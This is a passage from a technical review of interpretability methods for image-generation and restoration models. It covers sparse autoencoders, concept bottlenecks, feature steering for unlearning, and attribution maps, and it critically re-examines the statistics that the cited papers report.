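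In 2026, Fel, Kowal and Byun, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the assumption more directly in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They describe a variation on the sparse autoencoder. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each feature is a single direction. A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks and represents each activation vector with a few active blocks. It can use every direction within an active block, so a single concept can fill a plane or a larger space. It trains without labels, by reconstructing the activations.

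They applied the method to DINOv3, which doesn't generate pictures, and to the text-to-image model SDXL. For 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, they measured how many dimensions each block really used, with a quantity called stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\max_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the strength of the block's activations along its $i$-th main axis. A concept that lies on a straight line has a stable rank of 1. A concept with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 8/4 = 2, although it extends along four axes. With blocks of 16 directions, most concepts in DINOv3 had a stable rank between 2 and 4, and few had a higher one.

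One block was active on arches in both viaducts and churches. Its activations moved smoothly from one part of the space to another between the foot of an arch and its top. A standard autoencoder would have to reduce the block to one direction or split it among several features. In SDXL, moving around inside a "pretzel" block generated pretzels with different twists and knots, and a "hat" block varied the brim, the crown and the angle of view. The SDXL results are evidence from interventions in a generator, but the count of dimensions comes from DINOv3, and neither model takes a reference image to edit.

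The method may also overstate the number of dimensions. It can use only a few blocks at a time, so it reconstructs activations better if each block carries more information. Two attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and an open mouth, might end up in one block for that reason alone. However, the blocks leave most of their 16 dimensions nearly unused, which would be odd if this were the whole explanation. Fel and colleagues don't regard their answer as final.

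They also concede that straight lines have worked surprisingly well. In editing experiments, InterFaceGAN, StyleSpace and Asyrp all change attributes with straight shifts, and a single direction needs few labels and little computation. There may be less conflict here than it seems, because "hat" and "pretzel" are kinds of objects that vary in many ways, while most supervised probes are used to detect a graded property of an object, such as how gray the hair is. Such a property could well be one direction within a larger block.

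Straight-line shifts work less well over long distances and when the right change depends on the starting image. Shen and colleagues attribute InterFaceGAN's failures far from the boundary to the linear assumption. Zhou reports that StyleFlow, which replaces the straight line with a nonlinear model, edits faces more precisely. The failures of fixed offsets in Krey and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this pattern.

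Researchers can check whether a single direction represents an attribute by splitting the positive examples into subtypes and fitting a direction to each. For smiles, they could fit one direction to closed-mouth smiles and another to open grins. If the two directions have a cosine near 1, and each produces both kinds of smile when added to suitable faces, a single "smile" direction is a fair description. If their cosine is much lower than the cosine between directions fitted to random halves of the same pictures, the single "smile" direction is an average of at least two different directions.

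## Features trained to match labels: sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks

The probes, units and directions described so far use numbers that a model already computes. A researcher can also train a second, smaller network to convert those numbers into new ones that each stand for a single concept. Sparse autoencoders do this with a large dictionary of features, while concept bottlenecks use a short list of concepts chosen in advance.

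### A dictionary without names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts one layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The rebuilt $\hat{h}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimizes

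$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, discourages using many features at once.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), which sum to 7, or from 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty favors the single feature because 5 is less than 7. It also lowers that feature's activation, and with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is smallest when the activation is 4.5 instead of 5. Instead of using a penalty, many SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features.

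This loss has no term for concepts such as smiles or churches. Shuffling the features would leave it unchanged, so a feature's number, such as 5,824, is arbitrary, and someone has to work out what activates the feature to learn what it represents.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs without labels on a popular text-to-image model and found many features that people can interpret. Even before the first denoising step was complete, the map of active features predicted the layout of the finished picture surprisingly well. Interventions could change the composition in the early steps, the style in the middle steps, and only minor texture in the last steps. A feature that controls layout could therefore seem to have little effect if it were tested only in the late steps.

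Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most, but this can mislead them, as it did with the "sofa" unit in Bau et al. He et al. add that a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it's unclear which feature should be called "smile". Several features may also share one concept, a problem known as feature splitting.

### Choosing features with a phrase

CASL, the method of He and colleagues, searches for features that can produce a given concept. It first trains an SAE on the bottleneck activations of a frozen diffusion model. For faces, the SAE treats each of the 8 × 8 positions as a separate example and expands each position's 512 channels to 65,536 features. Training takes about six hours on one A100 GPU, and the reconstructed activations have a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the originals.

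Only about 1% of the features have an average activation above a set threshold, which He and colleagues count as a sign of sparsity. But a low share could also mean that most of the dictionary is unused. When they made the dictionary 32 times as large, going from 8,192 to 262,144 features, the share above the threshold fell from 6.3% to 0.4%, and the number of such features only doubled, from about 520 to about 1,020.

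For each concept, CASL then trains a linear map that turns feature activations into an edit:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta\,z + b_\Delta$$

The training data are 1,000 photographs and a pair of phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face". CASL adds $\Delta h$ to the bottleneck, generates the edited picture, and uses CLIP to reward changes in the picture that match the change in wording. A second loss term keeps the edited picture close to the original.

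The only supervision comes from one pair of phrases and how CLIP matches them to images, so it is weaker than supervision from attribute labels. A feature with a high weight in the map helps raise the CLIP score, but it may not track the smiles people would label.

To select features, CASL ranks them by the absolute size of their weights in the map and keeps the top $k$. The main editing results use only the top one. CASL multiplies the activations of the selected features by a strength $\alpha$ (128 for smiling), sets the others to zero, and applies the map:

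$$\Delta h_c = W_\Delta(\alpha \odot z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a list with the chosen strength at the selected features and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Under this formula, the edit multiplies the feature's current activation, so it does nothing where that activation is zero. He and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. A feature active only on smiling mouths could never add a smile to a neutral face. If CASL can add smiles with one feature, that feature must also be active on neutral faces, perhaps on mouths in general. The edit also moves the activations along a direction that the linear map learned from CLIP, not along the SAE's own direction for the feature. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the learned direction produces smiles, but weak evidence that the feature means "smiling".

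### How well one feature detects an attribute

He and colleagues tested the selected features by training a linear classifier on them. They used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples per attribute, so guessing would score 50%, and held out a fifth of the examples for testing.

| Attribute | Accuracy with 1 feature | Accuracy with 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Big Nose | 67.5% | 81.8% |
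| Young | 65.5% | 85.5% |
| No Beard | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Blond Hair | 67.7% | 93.8% |

With 400 test examples, the standard error is about 2 points, so the single features clearly beat chance. But the smile feature detects smiles poorly, getting a third of the faces wrong. He and colleagues write that all the classifiers exceed 93% with 16 features, but their own figures show this for only two of the five attributes. They also give no score for 16 random features or for an ordinary probe on the 512 channels, so it's hard to tell how much the selection contributes.

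The 99.3% for smiling looks too high. None of the four classifiers that He and colleagues trained on CelebA photographs exceeded 94% for smiling, and the annotators who rechecked CelebA disagreed about it on 14% of the pictures. One possible explanation is leakage. The activations came from 50 denoising steps, and if activations from different steps of the same photograph were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognized the photograph.

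Using more features improves detection but makes editing worse. When He and colleagues edited with more than the top feature, the side effects grew faster than the smile. They conclude that sparse edits are the most precise. If so, the best set of features for detecting a smile is different from the best set for adding one.

### The Editing Precision Ratio

The ratio that He and colleagues use to score edits is called the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

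$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |f_{\text{target}}(x_i') - f_{\text{target}}(x_i)|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |f_j(x_i') - f_j(x_i)|}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are a picture before and after the edit, each $f$ is a classifier's raw score for one attribute, and $L$ is the number of other attributes. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

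An EPR of 1 means that the edit changed the target as much as it changed the other attributes on average. EPR uses absolute values, so an edit that removed smiles would score as well as one that added them. The average can also hide one large side effect. Suppose an edit raises the smile score by 4.5, changes the gender score by the same amount, and changes each of the 38 other CelebA attributes by 0.9. The average side effect is then 0.99 and the EPR is about 4.5, even though gender changed as much as the smile.

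On CelebA-HQ, CASL had the highest EPR for all five attributes when measured with ResNet-18, though the ranking for smiling changes with other classifiers. Each score is computed from only 32 pictures, and He and colleagues never define the ± after it. It is probably the standard deviation across pictures. It can't be a standard error, because CASL's face similarity after smile edits is 0.566 ± 0.210, and a standard error of 0.210 over 32 pictures would imply a standard deviation of 1.19, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1.

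On that reading, the standard error is the spread divided by $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.66. For smiling, this gives 2.319/5.66 = 0.41 for CASL and 2.064/5.66 = 0.36 for its closest rival, SwiftEdit. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.41^2 + 0.36^2} = 0.55$. The same calculation for all five attributes gives the last column here:

| Attribute | CASL | Closest rival | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
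|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.465 ± 2.319 | SwiftEdit, 3.359 ± 2.064 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Big Nose | 1.060 ± 0.608 | Concept Sliders, 1.035 ± 0.775 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Young | 1.817 ± 1.117 | Asyrp, 1.685 ± 1.220 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Beards | 2.161 ± 1.080 | MasaCtrl, 2.059 ± 1.541 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Blond Hair | 1.386 ± 1.213 | SwiftEdit, 1.302 ± 1.014 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The difference for smiling barely reaches two standard errors, and the other four are each less than half a standard error, so these data can't distinguish CASL from the closest competing method. If every method edited the same 32 pictures, comparing the methods picture by picture could be more precise, but that requires the individual scores.

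The methods also ran on different generators, with Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CASL using a model that generates only faces. He and colleagues chose CASL's strength for each concept by looking at validation images. They describe CASL's shift as applied once during denoising in the main text, but at every step from 999 down to 500 in the appendix.

The comparison with Asyrp, which also shifts the bottleneck of a CelebA-HQ face model, is more convincing. For smiling, both methods average a CLIP score of 0.192, but CASL's edited faces have a similarity of 0.566 to the originals and Asyrp's 0.238, a difference of about seven standard errors. Some of this difference may come from CASL's larger training set, because its linear map was trained on 1,000 pictures and the Asyrp baseline on 100.

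### Assigning each concept its own feature

CASL looks for suitable features after the SAE is trained. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) instead changes the SAE's training so that each concept gets one feature. The goal is to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, from generating an object such as a horse. The study used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which has 20 objects and 50 styles.

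SAEmnesia first trains an ordinary SAE. For each concept, it then computes every feature's share of the total activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it. The feature with the largest difference between the two shares gets the concept. In a second round of training, an additional loss pushes up the assigned feature whenever its concept is present:

$$-\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

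Here $v_{i_c}$ is the activation of the feature assigned to concept $c$, before the SAE discards all but the largest activations, and $\sigma$ is the function used in a logistic probe. The loss is 0.69 when the activation is 0 and falls to 0.05 when the activation is 3. The loss applies only to examples that contain the concept, so it doesn't directly stop a horse feature from being active on cows. A sparsity penalty discourages unnecessary activity, and another term discourages correlations between features from different groups, such as objects and styles.

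The labels come from the prompts, so the images don't need to be annotated by hand. But a prompt such as "An image of Horses in Cubism style" doesn't specify where the horses are. The SAE trains on single patches, so a patch of sky in this image is apparently labeled as a horse.

To erase a concept, SAEmnesia multiplies the activation of that concept's feature by a negative number wherever the activation is above average. Its average score on objects was 91.5%, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron, an earlier method whose SAE is trained without labels. This score combines how often the erased object is gone with how well other objects and styles survive. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects in sequence, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy was 28.4% higher than SAeUron's. The CASL paper (He et al.) calls its method the first supervised alignment of this kind in diffusion models, but a version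 of SAEmnesia was already public in 2025.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) go further in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, where each concept has a fixed slot of 10 numbers from the start. The slot holds learned values if a prompt mentions the concept and zeros if it doesn't. A decoder rebuilds the prompt's encoding from these slots. The model needs no encoder or sparsity penalty because the list of concepts already determines which slots are zero.

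They trained this on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. To turn a brown-haired woman blond, they emptied the "brune hair" slot, filled the "blond hair" slot and generated a new picture. In the more than 50 pictures they checked by eye, the hair color always changed correctly, even in combinations missing from the training set. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

The slots are simpler than they seem. A concept's 10 numbers are the same in every prompt that mentions it, and the decoder is linear, so each concept always adds the same fixed vector $u_c$ to the result:

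$$\hat{x} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{prompt}} u_c$$

This is a linear regression of prompt encodings on a list of which concepts are present. Slots of one number each could represent the same vectors, so enlarging the slots, which El Harzli and colleagues suggest to separate concepts more finely, wouldn't make this version more expressive. More varied prompts might help. Because the method works on encoded text, it shows how prompts combine, not how the image model represents hair.

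### Forcing the picture through named concepts

An SAE sits beside a model, and the model can run without it. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, by Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), instead builds the concepts into the generator and trains the two together. A layer in the generator estimates the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the picture will have concept $i$. It also computes two vectors, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent", and mixes them:

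$$w_i = \hat{c}_i\,w_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)\,w_i^-$$

The rest of the generator receives these mixtures and one extra vector for everything the concepts leave out. To add a smile, the user sets its probability to 1. The training loss combines the generator's usual loss with penalties for wrong concept probabilities and for overlap between the extra vector and the concept vectors.

Image quality depends heavily on the extra vector, because no list of attributes describes a whole face. With the vector, adding the bottleneck to StyleGAN2 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance only from 9.0 to 9.1. When Ismail and colleagues removed the vector, the distance rose to 44.1. But the vector also lets information about the concepts bypass the bottleneck. Although the overlap penalty makes it perpendicular to the concept vectors, it can still carry the same information. For example, if the smile vector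 is $(s, 0)$ and the extra vector is $(0, s)$, they are perpendicular for every face, yet both record the smile. In the diffusion version, the layer comes after the U-Net's middle block, so information can also bypass it through the skip connections.

To test control, Ismail and colleagues generated pictures without a concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often a classifier then found it. With eight CelebA attributes, this worked only 25.6% of the time in a bottleneck GAN and 13.8% in a bottleneck diffusion model. The best conventional methods, which give the generator the labels as an extra input or steer it with a classifier, succeeded 9.2% and 7.2% of the time. With all 40 attributes, the bottleneck GAN still succeeded 23.1% of the time, while the conventional GANs fell below 3%.

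These failures also weaken the claim about attribution. Ismail and colleagues treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important for a picture. But if setting a probability to 1 usually doesn't produce the attribute, a high probability isn't good evidence that the attribute's vector produced the attribute. They also report surprisingly high classifier accuracy, at least 98% for every concept, while the CelebA classifiers in *CASL* stayed below 94% for smiling.

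### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

A built-in bottleneck requires concept labels for the training pictures and a generator trained from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by inserting a small autoencoder, CB-AE, into a generator that is already trained and stays frozen. The encoder turns the activations at one point in the generator into scores for each concept and 40 unlabeled numbers. The decoder rebuilds the activations from these, and the generator continues as usual. With eight yes-or-no concepts, there are 16 concept scores, so 40 of the bottleneck's 56 numbers are unlabeled.

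CB-AE trains on generated pictures that an existing classifier labels. One set of losses keeps the rebuilt activations and picture close to the originals, and another trains the concept scores to match the classifier's labels. A third is computed after swapping the scores for, say, "smiling" and "not smiling" and generating a new picture. It penalizes the autoencoder if the smile doesn't change or if other concepts do.

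Users can steer by making the same swap, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that it works better to search for a small change to the original activations, at most 0.1 per number, that makes the encoder predict the desired concept. This search doesn't use the decoder, so they also trained a version without one, the concept controller, which is essentially a small nonlinear probe.

The first two columns of results are for 64 × 64 CelebA faces with eight concepts. The training times, in hours on one V100 graphics card, are for larger generators.

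| Method | Steering success, GAN | Steering success, diffusion | Training time, StyleGAN2 | Training time, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bottleneck | 25.6% | 13.8% | 50 | 240 |
| CB-AE, swapping scores | 47.3% | 23.7% | 14 | 29.5 |
| CB-AE, searching | 61.1% | 38.1% | 14 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller, searching | 51.1% | 41.5% | 6 | 8.3 |

Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the built-in bottleneck's results, so they took its success rates from Ismail and colleagues' paper, which used different classifiers. The comparisons among Kulkarni and colleagues' own methods are more reliable. Searching beat swapping in both models, and the probe without a bottleneck beat the bottleneck in one of them. On StyleGAN2, the probe also left image quality unchanged, with a Fréchet distance of 7.65 against 7.66 for the original generator, while swapping raised the distance to 9.65. A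 bottleneck evidently isn't necessary for control, but it has the advantage of making the concept scores part of the path from noise to image.

Success also depends on the concept. People judged about 100 pictures per concept for each method. They saw a smile in 77% of the pictures that the concept controller had steered toward smiling, but a woman in only 20% of those it had steered toward female.

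The same paper has some of the best evidence on how much the source of the labels matters. The results above used classifiers trained on labeled photographs. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced these with CLIP, which needs only the names of the concepts, the accuracy of CB-AE's concept scores on StyleGAN2 faces fell from 86% to 67%. The success rate roughly halved, from 40% to 21% for swapping and from 62% to 29% for searching. A compromise with 128 labeled photographs reached 39% for searching. CASL uses CLIP to reward a change in a picture instead of labeling it, so the drop there could be smaller or larger.

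All of these generators start from noise. Applying CB-AE to a photograph would require inversion first, with the errors that this brings.

### Features that detect an object but damage the picture

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to steering with SAE features. They argue that these features can be good for finding an object in a picture but bad for removing it. Their criticism also covers *SAEmnesia*, which has the same first authors.

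An SAE's feature activations are never negative in normal use. Suppose a horse feature has an activation of 2 at some patch, and the erasing method changes it to −10. The layer's activations then move 12 units backward along the feature's direction, well past "no horse". The later layers may never have received activations like these in training. Weaker interventions keep the activations closer to normal, but often leave part of the horse.

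Cassano and colleagues tested four SAEs: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a supervised design from language models), and an SAE for the text-to-image model SDXL Turbo. At typical steering strengths, 19% to 84% of the steered activation values fell outside the normal range. A vision-language model flagged visible artifacts in 1% to 2% of pictures from the unmodified generators and 43% to 61% of those from the steered ones.

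Their alternative uses the feature only as a detector. It marks each patch where the feature is more active than average, adds the neighboring patches, and replaces their activations with those of randomly chosen unmarked patches from the same picture. Every patch then has activations the model itself computed. The removed-object columns show how often a classifier no longer recognized the erased object.

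| SAE | Values outside normal range | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, patch replacement | Object removed, steering | Object removed, patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Patch replacement caused far fewer artifacts than steering with all four SAEs. With the three for Stable Diffusion, it also removed the object about as often as steering did, or more often. The 8% for SDXL Turbo is less impressive than it looks, because the object was still there in most pictures. The removal score also counts a horse as removed when the classifier can't recognize it in a ruined picture, so some of SAEmnesia's 94.7% may reflect damaged pictures rather than real removal.

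People found artifacts in steered pictures more often than the vision-language model did. On a subset of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 annotators found artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, 10% of those with patch replacement and none of the unmodified model's. The vision-language model's figures for the same pictures were 40%, 14% and 10%. In a second study, people compared the two methods' pictures 1,183 times. They preferred patch replacement in 75% of comparisons and steering in 4%, and called both bad in 20%. For dogs and humans, patch replacement hardly reduced SAeUron's artifact rate.

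The damage is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Across the four SAEs, artifacts tend to be more common where more values are out of range. The overall length of the activation vectors doesn't follow this pattern. G-SAE causes fewer artifacts than SAeUron, but 99.5% of its steered patches fall outside the normal distribution of lengths, compared with 51.3% of SAeUron's. Patch replacement gives each patch realistic activations, but it may create combinations that the model has never computed, such as a random patch of grass next to a patch of sky.

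The detection isn't perfect either. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches that SAeUron's features marked, the object disappeared 49% of the time. In the other cases, information about the object had probably spread to neighboring patches.

Patch replacement suits objects that cover part of a picture. It wouldn't work well for most face attributes, because a portrait of someone smiling has no neutral mouth elsewhere to use as a replacement. For "old" or "male", the marked area might be the whole face.

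### Smaller shifts along one direction

*D-Scope*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a more favorable result for steering. It studies three text-to-image transformers (SANA, its faster version SANA-Sprint, and Nitro-1-PixArt) with the aim of changing one attribute of an object, such as the color of a dress.

D-Scope trains its SAEs without labels and names the features afterward. For each feature, it collects the most active patch from each of 64 pictures and encodes the patches with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. It then averages the encodings, giving more weight to patches where the feature is more active. When a user types "red dress", D-Scope picks the feature whose average is closest to the encoded text.

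Matching the encoding of "red dress" tends to find features for dresses in general, so a second version subtracts the encoding of "dress" and matches what remains. In a benchmark of 1,000 cases, the subtraction increased the average improvement in the target region by 40% on SANA-Sprint and 44% on SANA, but only 11% on Nitro.

A feature needs enough example pictures to be searchable, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. One of the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. CASL's cosine similarity of 0.993 is therefore weak evidence that it uses much of its dictionary.

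To steer, D-Scope adds the feature's direction only inside the outline of the dress:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R(t)\,\hat{u}$$

The direction $\hat{u}$ has length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of the model's activation vectors at step $t$. With $\rho = 0.15$, the shift is 15% as long as a typical activation vector.

Xu and colleagues compared this with a reference method that generates a second picture from a prompt describing the desired result and uses the full difference in activations as the direction. With the best SAE for each model, a single feature found from a phrase alone achieved 86% of the reference method's improvement on SANA and SANA-Sprint, and 78% on Nitro. The averages over all the SAEs tested were 82% on SANA, 79% on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro.

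But the test favored the method, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the greatest improvement. A useless direction would also tend to score above zero, since the best of several random changes is usually an improvement, and their benchmark table includes no random direction for comparison. They chose strengths for the reference method in the same way, so the percentages are more reliable than the raw improvements. The scoring is also circular, because SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the result. CASL's CLIP scores have the same problem.

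Improving the dress could also change the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the dress further. Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because D-Scope chooses a feature by the patches that activate it, while the side effects depend on what the feature's direction does in later layers.

The two papers don't really contradict each other. Cassano and colleagues erased whole objects by forcing features to negative values, while D-Scope mostly adjusted an object's color, material or shape with shifts scaled to the model's normal activations. Small shifts are less likely to push activations outside their normal range. However, D-Scope's two main measures, the match to the text and the change outside the object, don't test whether activations stayed in that range or whether the images contained artifacts.

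Neither paper tests a model that edits a reference image. Removing a concept could be harder in such a model. If a researcher erased a horse from the output tokens of an editor like FLUX.2, the reference tokens would still encode it, and the next attention layer could copy it back into the output.

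## Tracing an output back to regions of the input and to filters

Attribution methods began with image classifiers, which output an obvious number to explain. If a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" score of 0.9, researchers can divide that score among the input pixels. An image-to-image model outputs a whole picture, so researchers first have to choose a quantity to explain.

The choice of quantity to attribute determines what the attribution means. For a portrait, the quantity could be a classifier's smile score for the output, but then the map also depends on what the classifier responds to. It could also be the output's error against the true picture, if one exists. The brightness of an output pixel is a poor choice for a restoration model because it mostly depends on the brightness of the same spot in the input. Most of this research deals with restoration, so it usually explains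 edges, blur and noise rather than facial attributes such as smiles.

### From a blurred input to a sharp one

Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, explain one 16 × 16 patch of the output at a time, and only how much edge and texture it contains. Their detector adds up the local changes in brightness:

$$D(I) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \nabla_{ij} I$$

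A plain wall scores near zero and a striped one scores high, whether or not the stripes are correct.

The next step is to find how much each input pixel contributed to $D$. The gradient measures how much $D$ changes when a pixel changes slightly, but it can miss pixels that matter. Suppose an input detail of strength $x$ produces an edge score of min(1, 2$x$). At $x = 1$ the score has leveled off, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the detail would reduce the score to zero. Integrated gradients, a method from classifier research, starts without the detail and integrates the gradient as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is 2 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the total is 1, the full rise in the score.

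Classifier studies often start from a black picture and brighten it. Gu and Dong argue that this doesn't suit super-resolution, because a dim picture still has its edges. They start from a blurred copy of the input and gradually reduce the blur. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the picture at stage $\alpha$, from fully blurred at 0 to the real input at 1, and $F$ is the network, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

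$$\text{LAM}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D(F(\gamma(\alpha)))}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}\,\frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 100 stages are enough. The attributions of all pixels should add up to the difference between $D$ for the sharp input and $D$ for the blurred one, which provides a check on the arithmetic. A Local Attribution Map (LAM) therefore explains only this difference, so anything the blur leaves unchanged, such as overall color, receives no attribution.

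### How much of the input a network uses

To compare networks, Gu and Dong reduced each map to one number, the diffusion index (which has nothing to do with diffusion models). It uses the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |g_i-g_j|}{2n^2\bar g}, \qquad \text{DI} = 100\,(1-G)$$

Here $g_i$ is the size of pixel $i$'s attribution, $\bar g$ is the average and $n$ is the number of pixels. If one pixel out of four has all the attribution, $G$ is 0.75 and the index is 25. If two of the four share it equally, the index is 50. Similarly, a map would have an index of 10 if 10% of its pixels shared the attribution equally and the rest had none.

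Gu and Dong picked 150 test pictures from more than 30,000, choosing ones on which networks did badly and differed from one another. The table gives some of their averages. The receptive field is the area of the input that can affect an output pixel. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures closeness to the true picture in decibels (dB). A rise of 3 dB means the squared error has halved.

| Network | Receptive field | PSNR (dB) | Diffusion index |
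|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 20.30 | 0.8 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 20.96 | 3.0 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 20.96 | 13.4 |
| RNAN | whole picture | 21.91 | 13.2 |
| RCAN | whole picture | 22.20 | 16.6 |
| SAN | whole picture | 22.55 | 18.6 |

RRDBNet's receptive field is larger than the test images, yet its attribution is as concentrated as if only 13% of the pixels contributed. Evidently, a network can have access to a pixel without making much use of it.

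Across 48 networks, the logarithm of the index had a correlation above 0.8 with restoration quality. Gu and Dong conclude that using more of the input improves the result. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because 30 of the networks are versions of FSRCNN and EDSR in different sizes, and larger networks may do better for other reasons. EDSR and RRDBNet also have the same PSNR despite very different indexes.

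Transformers made the relationship less clear. *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer* (2022) reports that a transformer called SwinIR restores pictures better than RCAN while using less of the input. The paper still proposes a network that uses more pixels, reasoning that SwinIR's narrow range may cause it to restore wrong textures. *HIMOSA* (2025), which sharpens satellite and aerial pictures, presents its higher index as a sign that it focuses on meaningful context. But the index measures how evenly the attribution is spread and would stay the same if all the pixels in the map were shuffled, so it can't show whether the context is meaningful.

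The maps also showed that networks used wide areas of the input for regular stripes and grids, such as skyscraper windows, but narrow areas for people and animals. Gu and Dong take this to mean that super-resolution networks make little use of high-level content. If so, a search for a "smiling" direction in these networks is unlikely to succeed.

### Replacing patches to find harmful regions

LAM discards the sign of each attribution and explains edges that may be wrong, so it can't show whether an input region made the output more accurate. *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains accuracy instead. The method divides a 256 × 256 input into 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, replaces one patch and measures how the PSNR of a chosen output region changes.

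A black replacement would look like nothing the network met in training, and blurring does nothing to a patch of clear sky. Hu and colleagues therefore use random patches from other photographs, with the same noise, rain or loss of resolution as the input. The effect of patch $p$ is

$$\phi(p) = M(F(I)) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(F(I'_t))$$

where $M$ is the PSNR of the region and $I'_t$ is the input with the $t$-th replacement. If the region scores 24 dB with the original patch and averages 23.5 dB with replacements, the patch helped by 0.5 dB. If it averages 24.3 dB with replacements, the patch did 0.3 dB of harm.

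With 500 replacements per patch, one map takes 512,000 runs of the network, or about ten hours for a large transformer. A faster version tries three replacements per patch and continues with a patch only if at least one changes the PSNR by 0.01 dB or more. It needs 4.9% of the runs, and its maps are about 83% similar to the full ones.

These are the average percentages of helpful and harmful patches, in that order, for four networks on three tasks:

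| Network | Super-resolution | Removing noise | Removing rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRResNet | 7.0 / 3.0 | 3.7 / 0.3 | 1.4 / 3.8 |
| RCAN | 31.1 / 21.4 | 4.8 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 9.1 |
| SwinIR | 22.9 / 18.8 | 4.9 / 1.8 | 8.9 / 2.7 |
| X-Restormer | 38.3 / 27.9 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 29.6 / 22.4 |

In super-resolution, the networks that used more of the input also had more harmful patches. In one example, a single patch lowered RCAN's PSNR by 3.43 dB, which more than doubles the squared error, while the worst patch for SwinIR lowered its PSNR by 0.31 dB. Hu and colleagues trace RCAN's sensitivity to a layer that averages each activation map over the whole image. When they averaged over smaller areas instead, the worst effect shrank considerably.

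They also adjusted one pixel in RCAN's most harmful patch to make the output as accurate as possible, and gained 5.13 dB. That shows how sensitive RCAN is, but it's poor evidence that the original pixel caused the error, because a tuned pixel could fix the output even if the error came from somewhere else.

Every network relied on nearby parts of the input to remove noise, including networks that can draw on the whole picture. More surprisingly, networks trained on all three tasks at once also came to rely on nearby parts for super-resolution, and they performed worse on that task. Findings from a network trained on one task may therefore not hold for a general-purpose model with the same architecture.

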